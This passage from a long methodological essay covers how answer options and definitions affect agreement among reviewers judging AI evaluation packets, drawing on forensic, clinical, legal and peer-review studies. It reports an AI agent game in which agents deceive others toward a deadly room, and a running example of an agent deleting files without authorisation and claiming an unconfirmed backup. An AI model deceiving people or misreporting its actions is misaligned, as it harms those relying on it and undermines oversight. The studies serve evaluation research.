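Suppose 20% of reviewers accept only a pass, 20% accept only a fail and 60% find both reasonable. If the last group picks pass 90% of the time, the pass share is 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 74%. If that group picks pass 10% of the time, the share is 26%, and the majority verdict changes from pass to fail although no reviewer has changed their opinion of the packet. A warning at the top of the form about the harm of releasing unsafe models might cause such a shift.

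Working backwards from the verdicts to the opinions is impossible without more information. Each row of this table gives the same 74% of passes:

| Accept only pass | Accept only fail | Accept both | How often the "both" group picks pass | Consider a fail reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 26% | 0% | Not applicable | 26% |
| 49% | 1% | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 90% | 80% |

A safety team would want to know whether 26% or 80% of its reviewers consider a fail reasonable, but it can't work this out from the forced-choice result. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the distribution of response sets can be recovered from forced choices only if the task is *fully specified*. Otherwise, infinitely many distributions fit the same forced choices.

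### What "maybe" has to mean

In the formal definition, a fully specified task has as many options as there are possible response sets. A yes/no task has two options but three possible sets (only yes, only no, or both), so it is one option short. The paper proposes adding "maybe" and instructing raters to select it whenever both yes and no are reasonable. Each set then has its own option, the translation matrix leaves the distribution unchanged, and the recorded answers match exactly what the raters think.

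A "maybe" option needs an instruction that explains when to use it. Without one, one reviewer may use it for packets with two reasonable verdicts, another for packets she found boring or too technical, and a third may never use it because he thinks it looks weak. The analyst then has to guess again how reviewers turned their opinions into answers.

A team could also keep two options and add a rule such as "if both verdicts are reasonable, choose fail". This seems to fit the paper's informal description of a fully specified task, in which raters have instructions for resolving such cases, but it doesn't meet the formal definition because a fail could now come from either of two response sets. In the example, the form would record 20% passes and 80% fails. Like a default to reject, the rule may suit a filter that blocks doubtful outputs, but it hides which requirements need rewriting.

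"Maybe" in this sense also covers fewer cases than a hold. A reviewer who sees that Ruth and Irene each have a fair reading of "unauthorised" could mark both pass and fail. But Tom held because he thought neither verdict was justified yet, and the paper's list of response sets doesn't include an empty set. If asked to mark every reasonable verdict, one reviewer in Tom's position might mark both and another might mark nothing.

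Adding "hold" as an ordinary third option can make matters worse. Two options have three possible response sets, but three options have seven, because a reviewer may now also settle on hold or hesitate between pass and hold, between hold and fail, or among all three. A form without further instructions therefore goes from being one option short to four options short.

### Lower agreement, more information

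The answer options on the form also change how often two reviewers give the same answer. The next table shows how often this happens when two reviewers are drawn at random from a large pool with the same 20/20/60 split of opinions.

| Form | Same answer | One passes, the other fails | One answers "both", the other doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail; the "both" group picks pass 90% of the time | 62% | 38% | Not possible |
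| Pass or fail; the "both" group picks pass 50% of the time | 50% | 50% | Not possible |
| Pass or fail, with the rule "if both, choose fail" | 68% | 32% | Not possible |
| Pass, fail or both | 44% | 8% | 48% |

The last form has the lowest raw agreement and records the most information. The tie-break rule produces the highest raw agreement but obscures that most of the reviewers could have accepted a pass.

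In 8% of pairs, one reviewer accepts only a pass and the other only a fail. In the other 92%, both reviewers consider at least one of the same verdicts reasonable. The 92% figure helps in deciding whether a conversation could settle the matter, but it's a generous measure of agreement, since reviewers who mark both verdicts on every packet would score 100%. Anyone who reports it should also report how often reviewers marked both.

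### Choosing an AI judge

Guerdan and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI judges. Before using one, a company usually checks whether its ratings match those of human reviewers, and it may compare several models to find the best match. Forced choice can make it pick the wrong one. Suppose two candidate judges each rate the packet from the example many times:

| | Human reviewers | Judge X | Judge Y |
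|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only pass | 20% | 20% | 74% |
| Accept only fail | 20% | 20% | 26% |
| Accept both | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Choose pass when forced | 74% | 26% | 74% |
| Consider a fail reasonable | 80% | 80% | 26% |

Under forced choice, judge Y matches the humans perfectly. Judge X scores very poorly, even though its response sets are identical to the humans'. It differs from them only in which verdict it picks when both seem reasonable. If the company wants a second look at any transcript that at least half of its reviewers could reasonably fail, judge X correctly flags this one and judge Y misses it.

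Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice, using nine commercial language models and 11 rating tasks that covered properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. They asked each model both kinds of question repeatedly for every item, and used various measures of agreement to select the best judge. They then checked how well each selected judge decided which outputs to suppress and estimated how common a property was. Judges selected by the standard forced-choice method performed as much as 31% worse than judges selected by comparing response sets.

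The 31% is the worst case, and it depends partly on an assumption. The existing datasets contained only humans' forced choices, not their response sets, so the researchers modelled the response sets with one number per task, the probability that a rater who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. They varied this number over the range they had measured in the AI judges. In the example above, if a fail counts as the positive finding and the undecided group mostly picks pass, the number is 54/74, or 73%.

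An August 2025 version of the paper covered eight models, and its estimates for one fluency task ranged from 0.10 to 0.53. Models therefore differ a lot in how they choose when more than one option could be right. People may differ as much, but the experiment didn't test that. The equation also gives everyone with the same response set the same chance of picking each option, although, according to the paper, real raters may differ.

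Existing forced-choice data can still be useful. In the August version, measures that compared the full spread of human ratings with the judge's generally did better than measures that first reduced the ratings to a single correct answer. The best was nearly as good as comparing response sets until the modelled probability reached about 0.2 to 0.3. A company with a large archive could collect both forced-choice and response-set ratings for a small sample and use them to estimate the translation matrix. With 100 paired ratings, the researchers selected judges almost as good as those selected with complete information.

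Response sets take more effort from human raters, as the paper acknowledges. In a batch where nearly every transcript is clear, raters would usually tick only one option despite the extra effort.

### What counts as evidence for a category

Other AI studies used one fixed set of categories, but their results show which boundaries reviewers found difficult. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) scores the security measures of AI software from 0 (missing) to 3 (strongest). Two assessors independently scored 15 measures in each of two open-source projects, KServe and vLLM. They had a list of the files they could use as evidence for each measure.

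The two assessors gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases (60.0%) and were within one level of each other in 29 (96.7%). Kappa was 0.41 without weights and 0.73 with quadratic weights. In the remaining case, vulnerability scanning in KServe, one assessor gave a score of 0 and the other gave a 2.

Two scores within one level of each other can still lead to opposite verdicts. If a company passed any measure that scored at least 1, then going by the published scores, the two assessors would disagree on the verdict in seven of the 30 cases. If the company required a 2, they would disagree in five cases, and if it required a 3, in only one. Disagreement was greatest at the boundary between 0 (no measure) and 1 (a weak measure).

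Huang and colleagues traced the disagreements mostly to cases where the evidence was a written description with no artefact to inspect. A project's documentation may say that the team scans its code for vulnerabilities, but the files may contain no automatic check that enforces this. One assessor can give credit for the description while the other withholds it until there is proof.

The framework already had a rule that missing evidence scores 0. That didn't prevent these disputes, because the assessors first had to decide whether a paragraph in a README file counted as evidence. After scoring independently, they reviewed the disputed cases and gave the lower score where the evidence remained ambiguous. This produces a final score, but it doesn't help the next two assessors agree. The paper suggests tying such measures to specific artefacts, which could help them agree.

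The study is small, and the same two people scored everything. But the distinction between a claim and a check comes up often in evaluations of agents. An agent may state in its final message that it made a backup before deleting a folder, and the server log may not mention a backup. If the form's instruction is "pass if the agent made a backup", reviewers have to decide whether to believe the message.

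### Broad and narrow categories

When reviewers disagree about fine distinctions, a natural response is to use fewer categories. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much this helps. In the paper's game, four AI agents choose among four rooms, three with food and one that is deadly. One agent knows which room is deadly, and nobody instructs it to deceive the others.

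The researchers sort that agent's conduct into eight categories in three families. The honest family includes open disclosure, hints, and steering others away without giving a reason. The deceptive family includes proposing the deadly room to another agent, making false statements, falsely offering to take the deadly room, and staying silent or endorsing a plan that sends someone there. The third family, "mixed", is for agents that acted both honestly and deceptively in the same run.

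Three people classified 24 of the 392 runs. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.71 for the eight categories and 0.76 for the three families, so the broader labels improved agreement only a little. The annotators' average agreement with the study's automated classifier was also only slightly higher for families (91%) than for categories (85%), so about three-fifths of their disagreements with it were over the family. Those amount to only six or seven labels, but they suggest that the harder question was whether an agent had been deceptive, which merging the finer labels doesn't resolve.

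The finer labels also give readers information they need. Casey and colleagues count 73% of runs in the basic version of the game as deceptive, using a broad definition that includes leaving others uninformed. Only four runs fell into the two categories for false statements and false offers, though agents in other categories may also have lied. A reader who thinks deception requires a lie can see from the separate categories that most of the 73% were counted for other reasons.

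The researchers' method of assigning categories is a good model for review forms. A panel of three AI judges answers narrow questions about each message, such as whether it describes a room as dangerous. A fixed program then computes a category from each judge's answers and the game record, and the majority category is used. All three judges' answers gave the same category in 346 of 392 runs. In the basic game, one run produced three different families. A person settled it by applying the rule for "mixed", because the agent had both proposed a plan that left the deadly room empty and endorsed plans that sent someone there.

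"Mixed" is a finding about the agent's conduct, and a judge can be certain of it. Runs with incomplete records go into a separate category, "undetermined", which nobody needed in this study.

Casey and colleagues also had to specify whether each label applied to what an agent wrote or to what the others received. The two sometimes differ because the game can cut long messages short or deliver them late. Which one they judged changed the category in 13 of the 392 runs.

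### When to answer "uncertain"

In *Arya Forge*, Bhatnagar and Marla (2026) had two AI reviewers label 200 invented financial records intended for training other models. Both reviewers ran on the same base model. One question was whether a record was useful for training.

| | Useful | Not useful | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 151 | 34 | 15 |
| Reviewer B | 128 | 32 | 40 |

A and B agreed on 86.5% of records, with a kappa of 0.72, and both labelled 31 records not useful. The paper doesn't include the full table of joint answers, but these figures almost determine it. Of the 27 disagreements, 23 must be records that A called useful and B called uncertain. In at most two, one called the record useful and the other called it not useful. B was uncertain about at least 14 of the 15 records that A was uncertain about.

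The two reviewers therefore had similar doubts but disagreed about how much doubt justified an "uncertain". Agreement, measured as in the earlier table for reviewers A and B, was 0.94 on "not useful" but only about 0.5 on "uncertain". Asking the reviewers to reread the records would probably improve agreement little, but giving them a few examples just on either side of the threshold for "uncertain" might improve it a lot.

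On a second question, about numerical correctness, the reviewers disagreed on 40 records. According to Bhatnagar and Marla, every disagreement concerned a credit confidence score whose numerical meaning nobody had specified. B marked those records uncertain, while A treated the score as a separate signal and judged only the displayed calculations. Neither reviewer reported an arithmetic error in the roughly 395 values it checked. One sentence in the instructions about the confidence score could have raised agreement on this question from 80% to 100%.

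Both reviewers came from the same model, so they may share mistakes, and human specialists might disagree about other things. The study still gives reason for caution about Guerdan and colleagues' remedy, which is to tell reviewers to answer "maybe" whenever both verdicts are reasonable. This instruction makes a form fully specified in the mathematical sense, but it doesn't define "reasonable". One reviewer may call a reading reasonable if one in ten colleagues would defend it, while another may require four in ten.

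In the 20/20/60 example, suppose half of the reviewers who accept both verdicts adopt a stricter standard and accept only a pass. The split becomes 50/20/30. Agreement falls from 44% to 38% and contradictions rise from 8% to 20%, again without any reviewer reading the evidence differently.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies had reviewers judge the same AI evaluation evidence with both two and three options, and none changed only the wording of the middle option. Guerdan and colleagues come closest, but they tested both formats on AI models and had to model how humans would respond. They cite earlier research on forced choice in perceptual psychology, which gives good reason to expect an effect but does not show how large it would be for people reviewing transcripts of AI agents.

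A company could test how answer options change agreement by randomly assigning its reviewers to one of three forms. The first would offer pass and fail, the second would add "unsure" with no explanation, and the third would instead add a hold with a written definition. Everyone would judge the same packets. Comparing the first two forms would show the effect of adding a third option, and comparing the last two would show the effect of defining it.

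The packets would have to be ambiguous. Fifty packets like the 20/20/60 example, with one pair of reviewers per form, would produce about 19 contradictions on a pass/fail form and about four on a form with a well-defined middle option. Ordinary packets produce far fewer, so a company that used a normal week's work might see two contradictions on one form and one on another, too small a difference to show whether the form mattered.

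A team that can't run an experiment could still measure its own reviewers' habits. On a sample of packets, each reviewer first gives a single verdict and then marks any other verdict they would consider reasonable. If a reviewer marks both pass and fail on 30 packets and chose pass first on 27 of them, the estimated chance that they choose pass when torn between the two is 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 74% to 97%. If a colleague's figure is 20%, that difference is a likely source of their contradictory verdicts. People like to stand by what they have just said, so the first answer may influence the second, and this method probably understates how often reviewers see two reasonable verdicts.

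### What the options should specify

Until someone runs the experiment, the case for particular wording rests on the arithmetic and on the disputes in these studies. Together they suggest that each option needs a rule for when to choose it, and that the rule should cover the situations in which reviewers are known to split. For the file-server agent, the instructions could look like this:

| What the reviewer finds | Verdict |
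|---|---|
| The logs are complete, and every deletion was authorised on any reasonable reading of the requirement | Pass |
| The logs show a deletion that was unauthorised on any reasonable reading | Fail |
| The requirement has two reasonable readings that lead to different verdicts | Hold: unclear requirement |
| A log is missing, and no other server record shows what happened | Hold: more evidence needed |
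| The agent's message says it had permission, but no instruction or log confirms this | Hold: more evidence needed |
| One run shows a clear breach, and the logs of other runs are missing | Fail |

The last row sets which verdict takes priority when two rules apply. It relies on the assumption that a single breach is enough to fail the agent, and the owner of the requirement has to confirm that assumption. Under the fifth row, a description alone isn't proof, which addresses the problem that Huang and colleagues' assessors had.

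"Any reasonable reading" also needs a standard, or reviewers will disagree about it as the two financial reviewers did about "uncertain". The instructions could say that a reading is reasonable if the reviewer would expect at least one colleague in five to defend it. This threshold is arbitrary, but reviewers can compare their estimates, and the team can adjust the threshold after seeing how many packets end up on hold. Two or three worked examples of borderline cases would probably help more than the threshold.

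The form should also specify which record the verdict concerns. If an agent tried to delete a folder and the server blocked the deletion, a reviewer judging the attempt would fail the agent, while one judging the effect on the files would pass it. The wording "must not take unauthorised actions" doesn't settle this, because "take" could include failed attempts or only completed actions.

With these instructions, Ruth and Irene would each have to ask whether the other's reading of "unauthorised" is reasonable before applying their own. If both agreed that it was, they would hold the packet for the same reason, and the owner of the requirement would have one word to define. If Irene thought Ruth's reading was absurd, she would still fail the agent, and the disagreement would remain on record.

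For difficult packets, the form could also ask reviewers to tick any other verdict they would accept. A single verdict is easier to act on, but the extra ticks show whether reviewers who chose different verdicts actually disagree. If one reviewer chooses pass, another chooses fail, and each ticks the other's verdict, they agree that either verdict is acceptable. Their next step is to find out which reading the requirement's owner intended.

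## What other professions have learned from inconclusive verdicts

Fingerprint and firearm examiners have long had a verdict between yes and no, and researchers have tested how they use it on evidence whose true source was known. People who assess clinical trials have a middle rating too, and Scottish juries had a third verdict until recently. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS, by contrast, has twice had two committees judge the same papers with only accept or reject as final options.

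### Fingerprint examiners and the same prints seven months later

A fingerprint examiner compares a *latent* print, left by accident at a scene, with a clean print from a known person. The examiner can conclude that the same finger made both (an identification), that different fingers made them (an exclusion), or that the comparison is inconclusive.

*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) tested whether examiners give the same verdict twice. In an earlier test, 169 examiners had each judged about 100 pairs of prints, chosen to be challenging. Seven months later, 72 of them judged 25 of their pairs again without knowing they had seen them before. The table covers pairs on which the examiner had made no error the first time.

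| | Pairs from different fingers | Pairs from the same finger |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated judgments | 645 | 792 |
| Same verdict both times | 554 | 715 |
| Change to or from "no conclusion" | 91 | 68 |
| Change between identification and exclusion | 0 | 9 |

Of the 168 changes, 159 were to or from "no conclusion", which here includes latent prints too poor to compare. The other nine replaced one firm verdict with its opposite. Such reversals were more common when the first verdict had been wrong. When Ulery and colleagues separately retested 226 wrongful exclusions, the examiners repeated 68, changed 111 to no conclusion and changed 47 to the correct identification.

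A middle category can also be unstable. Before comparing a pair, examiners rated each latent as good enough for an identification, good enough only for an exclusion, or of no value. When they rated the same latents again, they repeated 93% of the top ratings and 85% of the bottom ones, but only 55% of the middle ones. They switched between the top and bottom ratings about 1% of the time. Examiners never unanimously put a latent in the middle category.

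Examiners disagreed with one another slightly more often than they contradicted their own earlier verdicts. On pairs of prints from different fingers, they contradicted themselves about 70% as often as they disagreed with colleagues. Much of the apparent disagreement between two reviewers may therefore come from each one wavering over borderline cases. An AI team can easily check this by slipping a few old packets into a reviewer's new batch. If the reviewer holds a packet in March and passes it in October, more discussion with colleagues won't fix that inconsistency.

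The examiners could also tell which cases were less reliable. A colleague reproduced their identification 85% of the time when they rated the comparison as easy or moderate, but 55% of the time when they rated it as difficult.

### Firearm examiners and a different kind of "inconclusive"

Firearm examiners compare the marks on fired bullets or cartridge cases to decide whether they came from the same gun. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports on 8,640 comparisons by 173 examiners. For bullets, it estimates a false-positive rate of 0.656% and a false-negative rate of 2.87%. Both rates are low, but examiners reached no conclusion on about half of the bullet comparisons.

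Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, asked whether inconclusive verdicts reflect the evidence or the person examining it. They describe two hypothetical studies, each with 25% inconclusive verdicts. In one, two of eight examiners call every item inconclusive and the other six always decide. In the other, every examiner calls the same one of four items inconclusive and decides the rest. The overall rate alone therefore can't show whether inconclusive verdicts come from particular examiners or particular items.

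Real studies fall between these extremes. Luby and Kadane calculate how much the rate of inconclusives varies from examiner to examiner and how much it varies from item to item. They then attribute to the examiners this share of the inconclusives:

examiner share = variance between examiners / (variance between examiners + variance between items)

They applied this to the bullet comparisons and to the earlier fingerprint test.

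| | Fingerprints | Bullets |
|---|---|---|
| All responses with no conclusion | 52% | 51% |
| Same-source pairs with no conclusion | 63% | 22% |
| Different-source pairs with no conclusion | 29% | 66% |
| Examiner share, same-source pairs | 6.5% | 53% |
| Examiner share, different-source pairs | 15.5% | 74% |

(The 74% covers only examiners who ruled out a gun at least once on the basis of its fine individual marks. A statistical model that allows for examiners having seen different items gives 7% and 20% for fingerprints, and 37% and 87% for the same group of firearm examiners.)

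Fingerprint and firearm examiners both gave inconclusive verdicts about half the time. Fingerprint examiners mostly agreed on which pairs were inconclusive, while some firearm examiners never used the verdict and others used it on more than 90% of their items. This difference may not be due entirely to the examiners. The fingerprint test had a wider mix of easy and impossible items, and when items vary more, a smaller share of the variation in verdicts is attributed to examiners.

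Laboratory policy explains part of the spread. The FBI does not let its examiners exclude a gun based on individual marks unless they have a gun of the same make and model in hand. The study left out FBI examiners, but other laboratories may have the same rule. An examiner who follows it has to call a comparison inconclusive when a colleague elsewhere would call it an exclusion. *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions* likewise finds that the rate of inconclusives differs starkly between regions with different norms for training and reporting.

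### Whether an inconclusive can be an error

The published error rates in the fingerprint and bullet studies include inconclusives in the denominator but not among the errors. Luby and Kadane recalculated the false-positive rates under other rules.

| Treatment of inconclusives | Fingerprints | Bullets: examiners who made exclusions on individual marks | Bullets: examiners who made none |
|---|---|---|---|
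| Count as correct | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Leave out | 0.2% | 1.8% | 100% |
| Count as errors | 21% | 58% | 100% |

The 100% error rate for leaving inconclusives out is arithmetically correct, though it looks absurd. Examiners in the last column never excluded a gun on individual marks, so the only conclusion they could reach about two bullets from different guns was that the same gun had fired both. They made that mistake 0.4% of the time and otherwise answered "inconclusive", so leaving out the inconclusives leaves only mistakes.

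*On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (Kukucka, 2022) recalculates the false-positive rate of a handwriting study without its inconclusive verdicts. Inconclusives made up 15% of the relevant verdicts, and excluding them raised the rate only from 3.1% to 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, who ran the study, replied that they had counted inconclusives as neither errors nor correct answers, since inconclusives did not add to the true-positive or true-negative rates either (*Reply to Kukucka*, 2022).

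The deeper disagreement is over what an inconclusive verdict means. Dror and Scurich (2020), in *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science*, argue that it can be right or wrong like any other decision. They would count it as a mistake to call a print inconclusive when it has plenty of clear detail. They would have a panel of experts, or the consensus of the examiners in a study, determine which items are inconclusive. An examiner who identified a suspect from one of those items would then be wrong, even if the suspect did leave the print.

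Arkes and Koehler replied in 2021 that an inconclusive verdict describes the evidence and that no ground truth can contradict it. Either the suspect's finger made the print or it didn't, but no comparable fact settles whether the print has enough detail. Weller and Morris (2020) had already objected, in a letter to the journal, that the proposal would present agreement among examiners as accuracy. Ulery and colleagues also say there is no absolute criterion for when evidence supports a conclusion, but they accept experts' collective judgment as the best available substitute.

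Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, review eight positions in this dispute and offer a way to resolve it that intuitive judgments about sufficiency cannot. They separate *method performance*, which is how well the verdicts distinguish same-source from different-source items, from *method conformance*, which is whether the examiner followed the procedure. An inconclusive verdict cannot be false, but giving one can violate the procedure. Similarly, a reviewer who holds an AI evaluation packet despite complete logs and a clear requirement has made no false claim about the model, but has misused the hold option.

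To show how well a method performs, they recommend publishing how often examiners gave each of the three verdicts on each kind of item. The false positive and false negative rates are not enough on their own, because both are zero for a method that always answers "inconclusive", just as they are for a perfect method.

Conformance only helps if a written standard exists, and fingerprint examiners mostly rely on expertise instead of a quantitative threshold. Dror and Scurich's worry is therefore fair in practice, because without a written rule nobody can show that an examiner broke one.

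### A test with 48% inconclusives

A commercial proficiency test from 2023 produced both kinds of inconclusive verdict. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes how about 280 examiners compared four bullets with a bullet from a known gun. None of the four came from that gun. One of the four came from an obviously different type of firearm, and 275 examiners excluded it, one called it a match and a few called it inconclusive.

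Those few inconclusive verdicts are hard to defend, since 98% of the examiners' colleagues could see the difference. A committee of the firearm examiners' professional association still did not treat them as errors outright. It wrote that they would be inappropriate if the differences were "discernible", which allows that an examiner who didn't discern them did nothing wrong.

On the other three bullets, examiners answered "inconclusive" 48% of the time, excluded the gun 32% of the time and wrongly identified it 19% of the time. Of the conclusive answers, 37% were wrong. Previous tests from the same company had usually produced error rates of 1% or less. The committee interviewed several examiners who had made false identifications, and some said they had misunderstood their laboratory's policy on inconclusives and guessed. Reviewers who have a middle option may still guess if they are unsure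 whether they are allowed to use it.

An inconclusive verdict can also be evidence about whether two samples share a source. In Luby and Kadane's analysis, the rate of inconclusives on same-source pairs divided by the rate on different-source pairs was about 0.33 for bullets and 2.2 for fingerprints. An inconclusive verdict should therefore cut the odds of a match to about a third for a bullet and slightly more than double them for a fingerprint. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, a study of 228 examiners, also found more inconclusives on different-source pairs and concluded that they predict different sources, the result associated with innocence. Jurors who treat such a verdict as neutral would be ignoring evidence in the defendant's favour.

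AI reviewers could have a similar pattern without knowing it. If most held transcripts later turn out to be fails, a hold is evidence against the model, but reviewers would learn this only by keeping a record of how past holds ended.

The forensic results are a limited guide to AI evaluation. Forensic researchers know which gun fired each bullet, and "same source" has one meaning, but there is no known correct answer to whether deleting the backups was unauthorised. Most of the examiners were also volunteers who knew they were taking part in a study. Each verdict concerned a single comparison, so the results apply to verdicts on individual items.

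### "Some concerns" about a clinical trial

Researchers who combine the results of clinical trials first rate each result's risk of bias. Many use RoB 2, a tool from the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane, which has three ratings: low risk, some concerns and high risk. Raters answer set questions in five areas, such as how the trial assigned patients to treatments and what happened to missing data. An algorithm uses the answers to propose a rating for each area, and raters can override it.

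The middle rating is thus defined much more explicitly than a forensic inconclusive, but it covers quite different problems. If a trial report leaves out whether staff could have predicted which treatment the next patient would get, and the groups look similar at the start, the algorithm gives "some concerns" because information is missing. It gives the same rating if staff couldn't have predicted the treatment but the groups differ at the start in a way that suggests something went wrong. Emailing the investigators might resolve the first concern, but probably not the second.

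"Some concerns" is also a complete rating. The team doesn't need to find the missing information before it includes the trial, gives it less weight or checks whether the conclusion holds without it. A low, middle and high scale suits that purpose because the team is grading a source of evidence. An AI reviewer deciding on a release can't use the scale unchanged, because "some concerns" doesn't determine whether the release should wait.

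If two raters reach different ratings, they can compare their answers to the detailed questions and find where they differed. Agreement on the final rating still depends on how they read the trial report, and an algorithm can amplify a small difference. One changed answer can move an area from "low risk" to "some concerns", and one area rated "some concerns" is enough to prevent an overall rating of "low risk".

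### The Scottish verdict of "not proven"

Scottish criminal juries could choose among guilty, not guilty and not proven. The last two had the same legal effect. The accused went free, and a not proven verdict did not itself trigger further investigation or a retrial. No statute defined the difference between the two acquittal verdicts, and judges told jurors only that both were acquittals.

A juror might have used "not proven" to mean "I think he did it but the prosecution hasn't shown it" or "I can't tell", or chosen it as a compromise with jurors who wanted a conviction. The public could easily read it as a mark of suspicion against someone the court had acquitted. The verdict had no definition, and it led to no next step that would have clarified its meaning.

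In September 2025, the Scottish Parliament voted for legislation that abolished the "not proven" verdict and raised the majority needed for a conviction from eight of 15 jurors to ten. The effects of the two changes will therefore be hard to separate by comparing conviction rates before and after.

The important difference between a "not proven" verdict and a hold is that the verdict ends the case, while a hold keeps it open. A criminal court has to reach a final decision, and it acquits when the evidence falls short because the defendant is presumed innocent. The verdict is more like a hold that has passed its deadline and defaults to release, which has the same effect as a pass even though the reviewers never gave one.

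### Two committees at NeurIPS

NeurIPS chooses papers through committees of several reviewers and an area chair, who recommends a decision. In 2014 its organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees, and the 2021 organisers repeated the experiment on a larger scale. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the 2014 results, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports those from 2021.

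| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement as a share of all papers | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Acceptances that the other committee did not share | 49.4% | 50.6% |

The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of all papers, though people often quote the last row as if they had disagreed about half. The 50.6% is the share of acceptances that the other committee didn't match, 203 of the 401 that the two committees issued in 2021. It is the probability that a different committee would have rejected an accepted paper.

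Beygelzimer and colleagues report that in 2014 the second committee rejected 49.5% of the papers the first had accepted. In the original counts, the second committee rejected 21 of the 43 papers the first accepted (48.8%), and the first rejected 22 of the 44 the second accepted (50.0%). Pooling these counts gives 49.4%, so the published figure is best read as an approximate average of the two rates.

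Counting withdrawn papers makes the 2021 committees look more consistent than they were. The 580 papers that neither committee accepted include 118 that the authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, so the committees never issued a final decision on them. Without these papers, the disagreement rate is 26.6%.

The measures can move in opposite directions. If the conference had also accepted every rejected paper that an area chair had marked as a candidate for promotion, disagreement would have risen from 23.0% to 29.4% of papers, but the share of acceptances that the other committee rejected would have fallen from 50.6% to 42.7%. Kappa, calculated from the disagreement rate and the organisers' random baseline, would have stayed at about 0.35. Becoming stricter wouldn't have helped, since the committees chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentations and only three were on both lists.

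Area chairs had something like a hold, although it didn't appear in the final decision. They could mark an acceptance as one that could be "bumped down" or a rejection as one that could be "bumped up". When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted these uncertain verdicts as consistent with the adjacent verdict, disagreement fell from 23.0% to 16.0% of papers. The doubt that area chairs marked therefore accounts for about 60 of the 203 disagreements. On 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite verdicts even though each was unanimous.

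Cortes and Lawrence's analysis of the 2014 scores suggests why. They split each score into the reviewers' shared opinion of the paper, the reviewer's general leniency or strictness, and the reviewer's individual opinion. After they removed the effect of leniency, individual opinion accounted for about half of the remaining variance. Reviewers who value novelty and reviewers who value rigour can disagree about a paper while both being quite confident.

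The committees' handling of ethical concerns is closer to safety review. In 2021, one set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers for an ethics check and the other flagged 22, but only three papers got both flags. Random flagging would produce less than one shared paper on average, so the committees agreed more than chance would predict, but when one flagged a paper, the other usually didn't. The organisers attribute the disagreement partly to reviewers' uncertainty about which papers to flag.

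NeurIPS verdicts are a better parallel for model-level verdicts than single fingerprint comparisons are, because a group discusses each paper and judges it as a whole. But a conference has limited room and tries to pick the best work, so a sound paper can be rejected in favor of a more exciting one. Whether a model meets its safety requirement doesn't depend on how good other models are.

### Comparing the four

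| | Does the middle verdict have a definition? | What follows from it? | Does it protect the reviewer from error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic "inconclusive" | Yes, but with no agreed threshold for enough evidence | The examiner neither links nor excludes the suspect | Yes, in studies that never count it as an error |
| RoB 2 "some concerns" | Yes, through set questions and an algorithm | The team decides how to use the trial | Only from criticism, since no answer key exists |
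| Scottish "not proven" | No | Acquittal, as with "not guilty" | Nobody scores jurors, but it may spare them an uncomfortable choice |
| NeurIPS "could be bumped" | Only as a candidate for moving up or down | The organisers may change the decision | No, since the committee still has to accept or reject |

The forensic case is the only one in which avoiding a decision improves the score. That doesn't prove that examiners avoid decisions on purpose. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* notes that little is known about how examiners set their thresholds in real cases, and a cautious laboratory policy would produce the same numbers. Still, the cost rule for holds predicts overuse whenever a hold has no downside for the reviewer.

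All four cases support giving a middle verdict a written threshold and a distinct consequence. Firearm examiners share a label but follow different local rules, and their use of it varies widely. RoB 2 has the most explicit rules but groups together doubts that call for different actions. "Not proven" had no definition and the same consequence as "not guilty", so jurors had no practical reason to choose one over the other. None of these cases experimentally isolates the effect of a definition, so they don't show how much the recommendation would improve agreement.

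The fingerprint and NeurIPS studies conflict on how much disagreement a middle verdict can account for. When fingerprint examiners changed their own verdicts, the change nearly always involved "no conclusion", but most disagreements at NeurIPS remained after allowing for doubt. The findings aren't strictly comparable, because the first concerns the same person on two occasions and the second concerns different committees. Between different fingerprint examiners, half of the disagreements on same-finger pairs involved a wrongful exclusion. Still, the contrast would make sense if a middle verdict helps most when reviewers are unsure about the evidence and least when they are confident and want different things. Tom's doubt about the missing logs is like the fingerprint examiners' doubt, while Ruth and Irene's dispute over "unauthorised" looks more like the disagreements at NeurIPS.

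The fingerprint and bullet results also conflict on whether a high hold rate points to hard evidence or to cautious reviewers. An AI team would have to find out for itself. Luby and Kadane's ratio is a natural tool for this, but it can mislead a small team. Suppose three reviewers judge the same 50 packets and each holds 20% of them at random. Each packet's hold rate rests on only three verdicts, so it varies much more than a reviewer's, which rests on 50. The expected variances are 0.053 between packets and 0.003 between reviewers, so a team using the formula would attribute about 94% of the holds to the packets, even though the holds were random.

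The fingerprint result holds despite this objection because about 23 examiners judged each pair, so chance could explain only a small part of the variation between pairs. A team with three reviewers should use a statistical model that allows for the noise, as Luby and Kadane also do. A simpler option is to have each reviewer judge some packets twice, because reviewers who hold at random will hold different packets the second time.

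## Combining several reviewers into one decision

Ruth, Tom and Irene gave a pass, a hold and a fail, but the company needs one decision about its file-server agent. It has to choose a rule for combining verdicts and organise the reviewing so that each reviewer reaches a verdict independently.

### The order of work

A panel can work in this order:

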